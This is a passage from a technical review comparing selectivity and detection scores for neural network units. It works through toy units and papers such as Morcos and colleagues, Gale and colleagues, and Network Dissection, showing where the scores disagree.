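*Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category*, a study of human visual cortex, uses the same ratio in another score. It computes (n − Σrᵢ/max) / (n − 1) from the mean responses to n stimuli, which simplifies to 1 − ρ with stimuli in place of classes. Applied to the class means above, this score would give D 0.89 and E 0.56, and would rank the five units in the same order as the index.

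### Many classes hide a second preference

Direction selectivity compares two responses, while the class selectivity index compares the response to one class with the average over all the others. This makes a high score much easier to get, because a unit can respond to a few of the other classes and still have a low average across them, thanks to the many classes it doesn't respond to.

If a unit responds equally to m out of C classes and not at all to the others, the average of the other class means is (m − 1)/(C − 1) times the highest, and the index becomes

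index = (C − m) / (C + m − 2)

| Classes the unit responds to | Index with 10 classes | Index with 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.982 |
| 100 | | 0.82 |
| 500 | | 0.33 |

On a data set with 1,000 classes, a unit that responds equally to 100 of them scores 0.82. The unit is not a detector for one class, yet its score is slightly higher than that of unit D, which responds to two classes out of ten. With many classes, the index of such a unit is close to (1 − f)/(1 + f), where f is the share of classes that the unit responds to. The index is then much more like a sparseness score over classes than a measure of preference for a single class.

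The index also doesn't measure how close the second-highest class mean is to the highest. With 1,000 classes, a unit with means of 10 for one class, 9.9 for another and 0 for the rest scores 0.998. Comparing only the top two classes, which is closer to the direction index, would give this unit 0.005. But it would also give D a score of 0, even if D's two classes are both breeds of dog. Reporting each unit's few highest class means avoids having to choose between the two versions.

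### Some class always comes first

A unit that responds at random still has a highest class mean, so its index is above zero even though it prefers no class. Suppose a unit's responses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 for every class, and the test set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, like ImageNet's validation set. The class means then vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. If they followed a normal curve, the highest of the 1,000 would typically be 3.2 standard deviations above average, at about 1.46, and the index would be 0.46/2.46, or 0.19. Averages of 50 exponential values have a slightly longer upper tail, which raises the index to about 0.21.

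The chance level depends heavily on the test set. With 10 images per class instead of 50, the same unit would score about 0.40. With ten classes of 1,000 images each, as in the CIFAR-10 test set, it would score about 0.03.

Sparse units have the highest chance levels. If a unit responds with equal strength to a random 1 percent of images in the set with 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, an average of 0.5 images per class activate it. The class with the most activating images most often has four, which gives an index of (4 − 0.5)/(4 + 0.5), or 0.78. A layer of such units would look strongly class-selective although none of them carried any information about class. Morcos and colleagues found that the index rises with depth in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet. If deeper units also respond to fewer images, a higher chance level could explain part of that rise.

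Neuroscientists have met the same problem with indices of orientation and direction selectivity. In *Robust quantification of orientation selectivity and direction selectivity*, Mazurek, Kager and Van Hooser (2014) concluded that the traditional indices are poorly suited to quantifying tuning. In a commentary, Tzvetanov (2016) pointed to their demonstration that even untuned cells can have high index values.

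A shuffled-label baseline shows how large the index would be by chance. The researcher keeps the unit's activations, randomly reassigns the labels among the images so that each class keeps its size, and recomputes the index. Repeating this perhaps 1,000 times gives the distribution of scores expected if the activations were unrelated to class. *The Interaction of Cue Type and Its Associated Behavioral Response* compares the selectivity of real neurons with the average over 1,000 such shuffles. *Anterior cingulate cortex provides the neural substrates for feedback-driven iteration* counts a neuron as selective only if its score exceeds 95 percent of the shuffled scores. Both papers use scores that divide a difference in means by a standard deviation, but the procedure works for any score.

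| Unit | Index | Average index after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.003 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| E | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Unit E scores below its chance level because its five active images come from five different classes, the most even arrangement possible, while most shuffles put at least two of them in the same class. Unit C has the lowest index of all, but that index is about 18 times its chance level. Unit B's perfect score would also rarely occur by chance, since only about one shuffle in 11,000 would put all five active images in one class.

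Shuffling corrects for noise but not for the effect of many classes, so the unit that responds to 100 of 1,000 classes would pass easily. With the 95 percent criterion, about 5 percent of units with no class information will pass too, or around 200 in a layer of 4,096. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (2025), which tests a different score on the units of trained networks, addresses these false positives with 10,000 shuffles per unit and a stricter threshold that accounts for the number of tests.

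The chance level matters even more when each "class" is a single image. Wang and colleagues defined a score called UnitMem to find units that memorise individual training images. It uses the same formula as the index but compares the unit's highest response to a single image with its average response to all other images. They first average each response over the random alterations, such as crops, used in training. They compared UnitMem with a version of the index computed on training images, using 10,000 images from 100 classes. In networks trained without labels, most units scored higher on UnitMem than on the index. Wang and colleagues interpreted this as memorisation of individual images.

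That result is likely even by chance. A unit whose responses to the 10,000 images were exponentially distributed and unrelated to class would have a UnitMem of about 0.81 and a class score of about 0.12, even if it had memorised nothing. The position of most units relative to the line of equal scores is therefore weak evidence. The comparison with networks trained with labels is more convincing, because their class scores were higher in the later layers, the opposite of the pattern expected by chance. Wang and colleagues also trained individual units further on one image and found that UnitMem rose, so the score does respond to memorisation.

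### Spread within a class and a raised baseline

A and B both score 1.0, although A responds to every image of class 1 and B responds to only one in twenty of them. The index uses only class means, so a unit scores 1.0 whenever one class has a mean above zero and all the others have a mean of zero. Even a unit that responds to a single image in the whole test set scores 1.0.

*Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain* notes that a ratio of two mean responses ignores response variability, and also computes d′ (d-prime). In its usual form, d′ is the difference between two means divided by the square root of the average of the two variances. With random noise of standard deviation 1 added to every response of the example units, d′ for class 1 against all other images is 10 for A, 1 for C and 0.27 for B. The class selectivity index is 1.0 for A and B and 0.048 for C, with or without the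 noise.

Unit C scores low because a constant 10 is added to all its responses, and it would score 1.0 without it. Adding even 1 to every response of unit A lowers its index to 0.83, and adding 5 lowers it to 0.50. Penalizing a constant is reasonable if noise grows with the overall level of activity, as it tends to in neurons, but less so in a network without noise, where the next layer can cancel the constant.

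### Negative activations and silent units

The index is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if no class mean is negative. Suppose the highest class mean is 1. If the average of the others is −0.9, the index is 1.9/0.1, or 19. If the average is −1, the denominator is zero, and if it is −2, the index is −3, so a higher score no longer means a more selective unit.

Negative means can come from baseline subtraction or from an activation function such as GELU, a smooth relative of the rectifier whose output dips slightly below zero. Researchers have tried several repairs:

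- *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* displays values above 1 as 1 and values below −1 as −1. This tidies the plot, but a neuron with a nearly zero denominator then looks perfectly selective.
- *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata* discards estimates when the two responses add up to less than a set minimum, or when repeated resampling of the trials gives widely differing values. This removes the unstable cases but also the units with little activity.
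- *A Bayes-Markov Neuromorphic Model of Cortical Orientation Selectivity* (2026) has responses between −1 and 1 and rescales them to between 0 and 1. A unit with responses of 1 and 0 to the two angles would score 1 before rescaling and 0.33 after it, because its zero becomes 0.5.
- Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, subtract the minimum activation when they use leaky rectifiers, which let through a fraction of each negative sum. The result depends on one extreme value. If a single image outside class 1 gave unit A a response of −10, the shift would add 10 to everything and lower the index from 1.0 to 0.33.
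- *Feature contamination* (2024) puts absolute values in the denominator and compares the top class with the mean of all classes, including the top one. It applies this to the GELU units of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions.

The absolute values keep the score between 0 and 1, but they also make it exactly 1 whenever the top class mean is positive and the overall mean is negative, because the numerator and denominator are then equal. A unit with means of 0.01 and −0.01 gets the same score as one with means of 10 and −10. Including the top class in the overall mean also lowers the maximum for a rectified unit to (C − 1)/(C + 1), so unit A would score 0.82 on ten classes. A difference in means divided by a standard deviation has none of these problems, because it does not change when a constant is added to every activation.

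The index is 0/0 for silent units, as S is. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), which tracks the index in a 50-layer image network throughout training, adds 10⁻⁶ to the denominator. A silent unit then scores 0, the same as a unit that responds equally to every class. A layer's average index can fall because units have gone silent or because they have become less selective, so the average needs to be reported with the share of silent units.

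### Mutual information with the class

The index is high when a unit responds much more strongly on average to one class than to the others. Mutual information measures how well the response distinguishes among all the classes. It is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the response minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards, measured in bits.

With ten equally common classes, the uncertainty about the class is log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, before observing a unit. Unit A is active for a tenth of the images, and the class is certain when it is active. When it is silent, nine equally likely classes remain, or 3.17 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.9 × 3.17 = 2.85 bits, so A carries 0.47 bits of information about the class. Unit D is active for a fifth of the images, which leaves two classes (1 bit), and silent for the rest, which leaves eight (3 bits). The average remaining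 uncertainty is 2.6 bits, so D carries 0.72 bits, more than A.

| Unit | Index | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.47 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.017 |
| C | 0.048 | 0.47 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| E | 0.38 | 0.005 |
| 10 to all images of five classes, 0 to the rest | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 0 to all images of class 1, 10 to the rest | 0.059 | 0.47 |
| 1 to class 1, 2 to class 2, and so on up to 10 | 0.33 | 3.32 |

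Both measures rank A above E, but they disagree about almost everything else. Mutual information is the same for A and C because relabelling the responses doesn't change how much they reveal about the class. The unit in the last row identifies the class of every image exactly but has a selectivity index of only 0.33. It is an extreme example of a caveat from Morcos and colleagues, that a unit with information about many classes would score low.

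Mutual information does not measure selectivity, however. An on-off unit has the most information when it is active for half of the classes, and such a unit is not selective in the usual sense. Mutual information also assumes an observer who can use the response in any way, whereas the next layer can only multiply it by a weight and add it to other responses. The next layer could not easily read the class from the unit in the last row, because telling class 5 apart from classes 4 and 6 takes more than one threshold.

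Mutual information is also harder to estimate. Activations are continuous, so researchers usually sort them into bins, and the estimate then has an upward bias of roughly (b − 1)(C − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits for b bins, C classes and N images. With 20 bins, 1,000 classes and 50,000 images, the bias is about 0.27 bits for a unit whose activations are independent of class. Shuffling the labels also estimates this bias. For unit E, shuffling would give about 0.007 bits on average, so the unit's 0.005 bits is not evidence of class information.

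Some recent scores combine the two ideas. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) includes an entropy-based score among several ways to pick neurons for steering a model that processes images and text. For each neuron, the method makes a histogram of responses for every class, calculates the uncertainty about the class in each bin, and averages over bins. The score is one minus the ratio of that average to its maximum, with a sign that shows whether the evidence favours the target class. Apart from the sign, this is mutual information divided by log₂ C when every class has equal weight. Unit A would get 0.14 and unit D 0.22, so a unit that perfectly detects one class out of many gets a low score.

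### The effect of batch normalisation

Morcos and colleagues measured the index and mutual information in eight networks trained on CIFAR-10, four with batch normalisation and four without. Batch normalisation standardises each feature map's values using their mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images, then applies a learned scale and offset. Many feature maps had a high class selectivity index without batch normalisation, but the index was substantially lower and mutual information was higher with it. Morcos and colleagues concluded that batch normalisation discourages feature maps that concentrate on one class and encourages maps with information about several.

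This is a plausible reading, and the difference between units A and D shows how it could happen. But a change in the baseline could produce the same pattern without changing what the units respond to. Suppose the weighted sum entering a rectifier follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and images of one class raise its mean by 1. If the sum centres on 0 for the other classes, the rectified means are 1.08 and 0.40, and the index is 0.46. If it centres on −2, the means are 0.083 and 0.0085, and the index is 0.81. Batch normalisation recentres the sums on zero before the learned offset, so it could lower the index.

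The same shift explains the higher mutual information. A rectifier that passes only sums more than 2 above the centre discards all variation below that point. Subtracting 2 from the output of the rectifier centred on 0 and rectifying again gives this rectifier's output, so it cannot carry more information about the class. For a single position, then, moving the centre from −2 to 0 lowers the index and either raises mutual information or leaves it unchanged. Averaging over a feature map complicates the argument but probably does not reverse it.

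Dead feature maps may also have contributed to the rise in mutual information. Morcos and colleagues note that the networks without batch normalisation had many of them. A dead map has an index of 0 and no mutual information, so having fewer would raise the average of both measures. Dead maps therefore cannot explain why the index fell. Morcos and colleagues do not describe how they estimated mutual information, but with ten classes and 10,000 test images, the bias from using 20 bins would be only about 0.01 bits.

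### Comparing the highest class with the lowest

Deshpande (2026), in *Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, uses the range of the class means instead:

(highest class mean − lowest class mean) / highest class mean

The score is 0 if the highest mean is below 10⁻⁶. Deshpande applied it to a network that finds names in text and sorts them into types, such as people, places and organisations. The network has a layer of 128 or 256 "receptor" units modelled on the receptors of the nose, and Deshpande wanted to see whether these units specialise in particular types of name.

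This score is 1 for any unit that is silent for at least one class. Units A, B, D and E therefore score 1.0, as does the reversed unit, which is silent for class 1 and responds equally to the other nine. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, any sparse unit would easily meet this condition. With 50 images per class, a unit active for a random 1 percent of images is silent for about 60 percent of classes. The unit with exponential responses and no class information never has a class mean of zero, but it would still score about 0.60 there, compared with about 0.21 on the class selectivity index.

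With three name types the problem is smaller but still serious. Deshpande reports scores from 0.44 to 0.83 for the receptors and describes them as highly specialised, with some responding exclusively to one type. A score of 0.83 means that the lowest class mean is 17 percent of the highest, whatever the mean for the third type. If the means are 10, 1.7 and 1.7, the class selectivity index is 0.71. If they are 10, 10 and 1.7, the index is 0.26 and the unit responds equally to two types. For a unit that Deshpande scores at 0.44, the index could be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.28. A unit that responded exclusively to one type would have a Deshpande score of 1.0, so the reported range doesn't support the claim of exclusive responses, although Deshpande's plots of mean activations show that many units favour some types over others.

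The formula also leaves out words that are not part of a name, which make up most of a sentence. A unit that responded more strongly to these words than to any name could still score 0.83. Adding a "not a name" class would reveal such units.

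## Precision, recall and other measures of a unit as a detector

Units A and B both have a class selectivity index of 1.0, although B's activation is zero for 95 of the 100 images in its class. Detection measures distinguish the two units by counting the errors that result from using a threshold on a unit's activation to pick out a class. The measures differ mainly in where they put the threshold and which errors they count.

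### Four outcomes at one threshold

With a threshold of 5, unit D sorts the 1,000 images as follows when tested for class 1.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Images of class 1 | 100 hits | 0 misses |
| All other images | 100 false positives | 800 correct rejections |

Recall is the share of images in the class that are above the threshold, here 100/100, or 1. The false-positive rate is the share of the other images that are above the threshold, 100/900, or about 0.11. Specificity is one minus this rate. Precision is the share of above-threshold images that belong to the class, 100/200, or 0.5. The false-discovery share is one minus precision, also 0.5.

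Recall and the false-positive rate each come from one row of the table, so they stay the same if the class becomes rarer in the test set. Precision uses both rows, so it falls.

### A gap between the class and everything else

Localist selectivity is the gap between a unit's lowest activation for any member of a class and its highest activation for any input outside the class. Bowers and his co-authors used it in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* (2014). Bowers, Vankov and colleagues used it again in *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), on a network with 200 hidden units that had learned to recall lists of made-up three-letter words. They recorded each unit's response to all 1,000 possible words. One unit was active for the words that contained the letter K and inactive for the others, with a gap of 0.73 on a scale where activations run from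 0 to 1. A unit that is less active for words with a particular letter than for all other words gets a negative score, down to −1.

The score depends on only two activations in the column, so one mislabelled image can remove the gap. A gap also becomes less likely as the test set grows, because larger sets contain more extreme values. Suppose a unit's activations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean for the class is 7 higher than the mean for other images. With 100 class images and 900 others, the lowest class activation would typically be about 2.5 below its mean and the highest activation among the others about 3.2 above theirs, which leaves a gap. With 100 times as many images, these distances would add up to about 8, so the groups would overlap even though the unit had not changed.

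*Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021), a doctoral thesis by one of Gale's co-authors, reports results consistent with this. In small networks trained on measurements of 150 flowers, about two thirds of the hidden units perfectly separated one species from the others. In networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on up to 10,000 images, only 6 of 3,529 units perfectly separated one digit from the others. The flower task is also easier and has three classes instead of ten, so test-set size is only part of the explanation. Martin gives a score of 0 to any unit whose classes overlap, which was 70 percent of all his units, so the measure can't distinguish a nearly perfect detector from a useless one.

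Rectified units have no upper limit, so a researcher has to rescale their activations before comparing gaps. Dividing unit C's activations by their maximum gives a gap of 0.09, but subtracting the minimum first gives 1.0. Martin also criticises the cut-off for calling a unit localist, which was 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in different papers by Bowers and his co-authors. The size of the gap was also not a good guide to a unit's role. The network still recalled words containing the letter I after Bowers and colleagues removed a unit with a score of 0.99 for that letter, but it failed on all of them after they removed another unit with a score of 0.42.

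Gale and colleagues turned the same idea into a graded score, recall at perfect precision. It is the share of a class's images that activate the unit more than any image outside the class does. A localist unit scores 1. Unit B scores 0.05, and D scores 0 because images of class 2 tie with those of class 1. A single image from outside the class reduces the score to 0 if it activates the unit more than every image in the class.

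Gale and colleagues therefore also computed recall at 95 percent precision, which allows one false positive for every 19 true positives. But if a class has fewer than 19 images in the test set, the score is still 0 whenever an image from another class activates the unit most strongly.

### The images that activate a unit most

Top-K precision uses only the highest activations. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used it in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* to compare two networks with the same architecture, one trained to recognise objects and the other to recognise scenes such as kitchens and bedrooms. To find the part of an image that drove a unit, they covered small patches in about 5,000 places and recorded how much the activation changed each time.

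Zhou and colleagues then showed online workers the 60 image segments that activated each unit most. The workers named the theme the segments shared, marked those that did not fit, and put the theme in one of six categories, from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's precision was the share of its 60 segments that fitted the theme. Around 60 percent of the units in each layer scored above 0.75, the cut-off the researchers chose for analysing what the units respond to.

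Gale and colleagues approximated this method by replacing the workers' labels with the network's learned classes and taking the share of the 60 images in the most common class. The two versions can give very different results. Zhou and colleagues report that 15 of the 256 units in one late layer of the object network detect dogs, but the network's dog classes are individual breeds. If a unit responds equally to 100 breeds, all of its top 60 images fit the label "dog", a precision of 1, but usually only about three come from the most common breed, a precision of 0.05.

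The versions also differ in their chance levels. With labels from 1,000 classes, a unit with no class information would usually have at most two of its 60 top images in the same class, a precision of about 0.03. High precision therefore rarely arises by chance, unlike high values of the class selectivity index. With free labels, the chance level is harder to calculate because workers choose the theme after seeing the images, and a broad theme such as "blue" may fit many of them. Asking workers to label 60 randomly chosen segments would give a baseline.

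Neither version depends on the unit's weaker responses. Sixty images are less than 0.01 percent of Gale and colleagues' 721,536. For one AlexNet unit, 59 of the top 60 images show monarch butterflies, but the test set contains 1,241 monarchs, so recall at that threshold is 0.05. *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, an earlier comparison on the same network, also concluded that precision suggests much more selectivity than is warranted. That is true if precision is supposed to show that a unit detects a class, but it is less of an objection to the narrower claim that the images that activate the unit most have something in common, which is mostly what Zhou and colleagues measured.

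Martin points out that if K is larger than the class, even a perfect detector can't score 1. With 50 images per class and a K of 60, the maximum is 0.83. Martin sets K to the number of images in the class. Precision and recall then have the same denominator and are equal, so this version does penalise misses.

### Ties at zero

Unit B is active for only five images. Its 100 most activating images are those five and 95 of the 995 images that tie at zero, and the activations don't determine which 95. If a program chooses the 95 at random, about nine are from class 1, and B's precision for class 1 averages 0.14. If it chooses them in file order and the file begins with class 1, all 95 are from class 1 and B's precision for that class is 1.0. If the file begins with class 10, B looks like a detector for class 10, with a precision of 0.95.

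E has the same problem. If ties were broken at random, its most common class would make up about 15 percent of its top 100 images, the same as for a unit with no class information. If ties were broken in file order, E would score 0.95 or 0.96. Ties can also occur at the top of the range. Martin found a unit in a network with sigmoid functions whose activation was exactly 1 for 6,820 test images, so the order of the data set determined which of them entered the calculation.

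When fewer than K images have an activation above zero, one remedy is to count only those images, as Martin does. B then scores 1.0 and E scores 0.2, which at least reflects what the units respond to. But the rule gives a perfect score to any unit that responds to only one image. Martin shows one such unit, trained on digits, with a precision of 1.0, a class selectivity index of 1.0 and a maximum informedness below 0.01. Precision therefore needs to be reported with the number of active images.

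### Informedness and rare classes

Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate. It is 1 for a perfect test, 0 for one that does no better than guessing, and negative for one that does worse. Maximum informedness is the highest informedness a unit reaches over all classes and thresholds. Unlike top-K precision, it depends on class members and non-members on both sides of the threshold, and the threshold can lie anywhere in the unit's activation range.

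That freedom can produce odd results. Martin describes a unit in a network trained on pictures of clothing whose best threshold for one class is 1 percent of the unit's maximum activation. All images of that class are above the threshold, but so are 26 percent of the others, so the informedness is 0.74. The class selectivity index and precision pick two other classes for this unit. All three results follow from the definitions, since the index picks the class with the highest mean activation, precision picks the one with the most images near the maximum, and informedness picks the one with the fewest images near zero.

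Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, argues for informedness over more common measures. Precision and recall, he writes, are biased and should not be used without knowing their chance levels, and a system that is worse in terms of informedness can look better on them. The argument about precision is sound, but the base rate, the share of inputs that belong to the class, can also make informedness misleading. If p is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

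precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

If a class makes up 1,000 of a million images, a unit with a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 is above its threshold for 900 images of the class and 49,950 others. Its informedness is high, at 0.85, but its precision is only about 2 percent, so about 98 of every 100 images above the threshold show something else.

| False-positive rate (recall 0.9) | Informedness | Precision at a base rate of 0.001 | Precision at a base rate of 0.1 |
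|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.47 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.8999 | 0.90 | 0.999 |

For the rare class, precision rises from 2 to 90 percent while informedness increases by only 0.05. Informedness therefore makes units look like better detectors of rare classes than they are, and any single class out of a thousand is rare in this sense. A unit that responds equally to 100 of 1,000 classes and to nothing else has an informedness of 0.90 for each of them, but a precision of 0.01. Its class selectivity index of 0.82 is also high, though lower than its informedness.

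A precision of 2 percent can also understate how informative a unit is. It is 18 times the base rate, so an activation above the threshold is evidence for the class, and the next layer could combine it with evidence from other units. Informedness is better for comparing units across test sets with different mixtures of classes, while precision is better for deciding whether "butterfly" is a fair label for a unit. Readers can calculate both if a paper reports recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate.

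Gale and colleagues define the false-alarm rate as the false-positive rate, but report a value above 99 percent for an AlexNet unit with an informedness of 0.91. Informedness is recall minus the false-positive rate, and recall can't exceed 1, so that unit's false-positive rate is at most 0.09. The reported figure is evidently a false-discovery share, the fraction of the unit's detections that are false, although an informedness of 0.91 implies a maximum share of about 98 percent for a class with 1,241 of the 721,536 images.

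Choosing the best class and threshold also raises the chance level. If a unit's graded responses were unrelated to class, the best of 1,000 classes with 50 images each would typically have an informedness of about 0.27. With about 720 images per class, as in Gale and colleagues' data, it would be about 0.07. Shuffling the labels gives this chance level, as it does for the class selectivity index.

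### Every threshold at once

The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the activation threshold is lowered. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen class member activates the unit more than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counted as half. Maximum informedness is the curve's greatest height above the diagonal for random guessing. For an on-off unit, the curve has only one corner and AUC equals (1 + informedness)/2, so each score determines the other.

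AUC uses the order of all the activations, but gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive axis. For a class with a base rate of 0.001, precision can be above one half only when the false-positive rate is below about 0.001, the first thousandth of that axis. The unit with 2 percent precision has an AUC of 0.925 if it is an on-off unit. This may be why Martin reports that AUC was unreliable in preliminary tests with unequal classes, though he gives no details.

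Average precision also covers the whole order but gives more weight to the top. It ranks images from most to least activating, takes the precision at the position of each class member, and averages these values over the class. A class member ranked below many outsiders adds little. Guessing gives roughly the base rate, compared with 0.5 for AUC, and the on-off unit with an AUC of 0.925 has an average precision of 0.016. Zhou and colleagues computed average precision for units they had labelled as object detectors, to test how well the units located those objects in fully annotated scenes. Martin found that average precision performed much like maximum informedness in his small networks, which had at most ten classes. The two measures should differ much more with a thousand classes.

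The d′ score, the difference between the two groups' mean activations in standard deviations, also summarises the whole range of thresholds. In signal detection theory, it can be calculated from a single threshold as z(recall) − z(false-positive rate), where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a proportion p of the area below it. A recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 give 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. The two calculations agree if both groups' activations are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and AUC and maximum informedness can then also be calculated from d′.

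Rectified units rarely meet that condition. Unit B has a false-positive rate of zero, so the threshold formula gives an infinite d′, while the formula based on means and variances gives 0.32. Without noise, d′ is also infinite for A and C, because neither unit varies within the class or outside it. The d′ values in the table are therefore computed after adding normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the other scores are computed without noise. All scores are for class 1, which contains one of the five images that activate E. Top-100 precision breaks ties at random, while average precision treats tied images as one block and gives each the precision reached at the end of the block.

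| Score | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localist gap, as a share of the maximum | 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Recall at perfect precision | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-100 precision | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Maximum informedness | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.525 | 1.0 | 0.94 | 0.503 |
| Average precision | 1.0 | 0.145 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| d′, with noise | 10 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.04 |

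Unit C, which came last on every sparseness score, ties with A on five of the seven measures because these depend only on the order of the activations. Adding the same noise to the other calculations would lower C's informedness to 0.38 and leave A's at almost 1. B drops from the top of the sparseness tables to near chance on most measures because it misses 95 percent of its class. D varies most, from 0 to 0.94 on the scores with a maximum of 1, because the scores differ in how heavily they weight its 100 false positives.

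### Network Dissection

The measures so far ask whether an image contains a class. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, asked instead whether a convolutional unit is active in the right part of the image. They built a data set called Broden from existing collections in which people had labelled most images pixel by pixel with objects, parts and materials, while textures and scenes had labels for the whole image. They generated the colour labels automatically, giving every pixel one of eleven common colour names. The method has four steps:

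1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and set the threshold so that 0.5 percent of these values exceed it.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels and mark the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked and the labelled region by the number in either, adding up over the data set. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.
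4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

IoU is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false positives. It leaves out correct rejections, so, like precision, it depends on the base rate. In terms of precision P and recall R, it is 1/(1/P + 1/R − 1). An IoU of 0.04 could come from a precision and a recall of 0.08 each, or from a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.04.

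*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the cut-off as surprisingly low and unexplained, and notes that even the best example units reach only about 30 percent. The criticism is fair for units that match small concepts, but the fixed threshold in the first step also limits the maximum IoU. If a unit marks 0.5 percent of all pixels and a concept covers 5 percent of them, IoU can be at most 0.1. The table shows the effect of this limit, assuming that the unit marks exactly 0.5 percent of the pixels on which it is scored.

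| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Precision at an IoU of 0.04 | Recall at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| 20% | 0.025 | cannot reach 0.04 | cannot reach 0.04 |

The same cut-off is therefore lenient for small concepts and nearly impossible to meet for large ones. A unit that responded only to sky might fail because sky fills too much of the pictures. Even at an IoU of 0.3, when precision and recall are equal, both are about 0.46, which is higher than the IoU but still well short of a reliable detector.

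Bau and colleagues defend the cut-off by reporting that other values change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This supports their comparisons between networks, but not calling a particular unit a "detector". They also had people check the labels against 15 highly activating image patches per unit. Among the units that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of labels written by humans. In the first layer the figures were 37 and 82 percent, partly because Broden has few suitable concepts for such simple patterns.

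Network Dissection's strongest evidence that its score measures something real comes from rotating the layer's activations, which mixes the units together without losing any information. A random rotation reduced the number of different concepts that had a detector by 80 percent. If the 0.04 cut-off were so low that any direction could pass it, rotation should have made little difference.

A later version of the method, in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), marks the top 1 percent of activations instead of the top 0.5 percent. This doubles the highest possible IoU for any concept that covers at least 1 percent of the pixels, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. One unit in a network trained on scenes had an IoU of 0.09 for airplanes, which could mean a precision and a recall of about 0.17 each, or a precision of 1 and a recall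 of 0.09. The paper also reports how well the unit distinguishes ImageNet photographs with airplanes from those without. This whole-image test does not depend on how much of the picture the airplane fills.

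## Where the scores disagree about the same units

The earlier tables scored units A to E with one group of measures at a time. When the results are compared, which unit is the most selective depends on the score used. Researchers have found similar disagreements between scores for units in trained networks.

### One table for the five units

Hoyer sparseness and the Gini index put the five units in the same order as S. AUC and average precision put them in the same order as maximum informedness. The table omits these four scores. An equals sign in the last column marks a tie.

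| Score | A | B | C | D | E | Order, most selective first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.90 | 0.996 | 0.0009 | 0.80 | 0.996 | B = E, A, D, C |
| Excess kurtosis | 5.1 | 195 | 5.1 | 0.25 | 195 | B = E, A = C, D |
| Class selectivity index | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.048 | 0.80 | 0.38 | A = B, D, E, C |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.47 | 0.017 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.005 | D, A = C, B, E |
| Localist gap | 1.0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | A, C, B = D = E |
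| Recall at perfect precision | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | A = C, B, D = E |
| Top-100 precision | 1.0 | 0.14 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | A = C, D, B, E |
| Maximum informedness | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.89 | 0.006 | A = C, D, B, E |
| d′, with noise | 10 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.04 | A, D, C, B, E |

The thirteen scores, including the four left out, rank the units in eight different orders. Every unit ranks first or ties for first on at least one score: A and C on precision, B and E on S, and D on mutual information. For eight of the ten possible pairs of units, at least two scores in the table disagree about which unit ranks higher.

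| Pair | Scores that favour one | Scores that favour the other | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B: S, kurtosis | A: mutual information and all the detection scores | B is silent for 95 of the 100 images in its class |
| A and E | E: S, kurtosis | A: all the others | E's five images come from five classes, and S and kurtosis don't use labels |
| A and D | D: mutual information | A: all the others | D's second class adds information but also 100 false positives |
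| B and C | B: S, kurtosis, class selectivity index | C: all the others | C has a constant 10 in every response, and B misses most of its class |
| B and D | B: S, kurtosis, class selectivity index, recall at perfect precision | D: mutual information, precision, informedness, d′ | B has many misses and no false positives, and D has the reverse |
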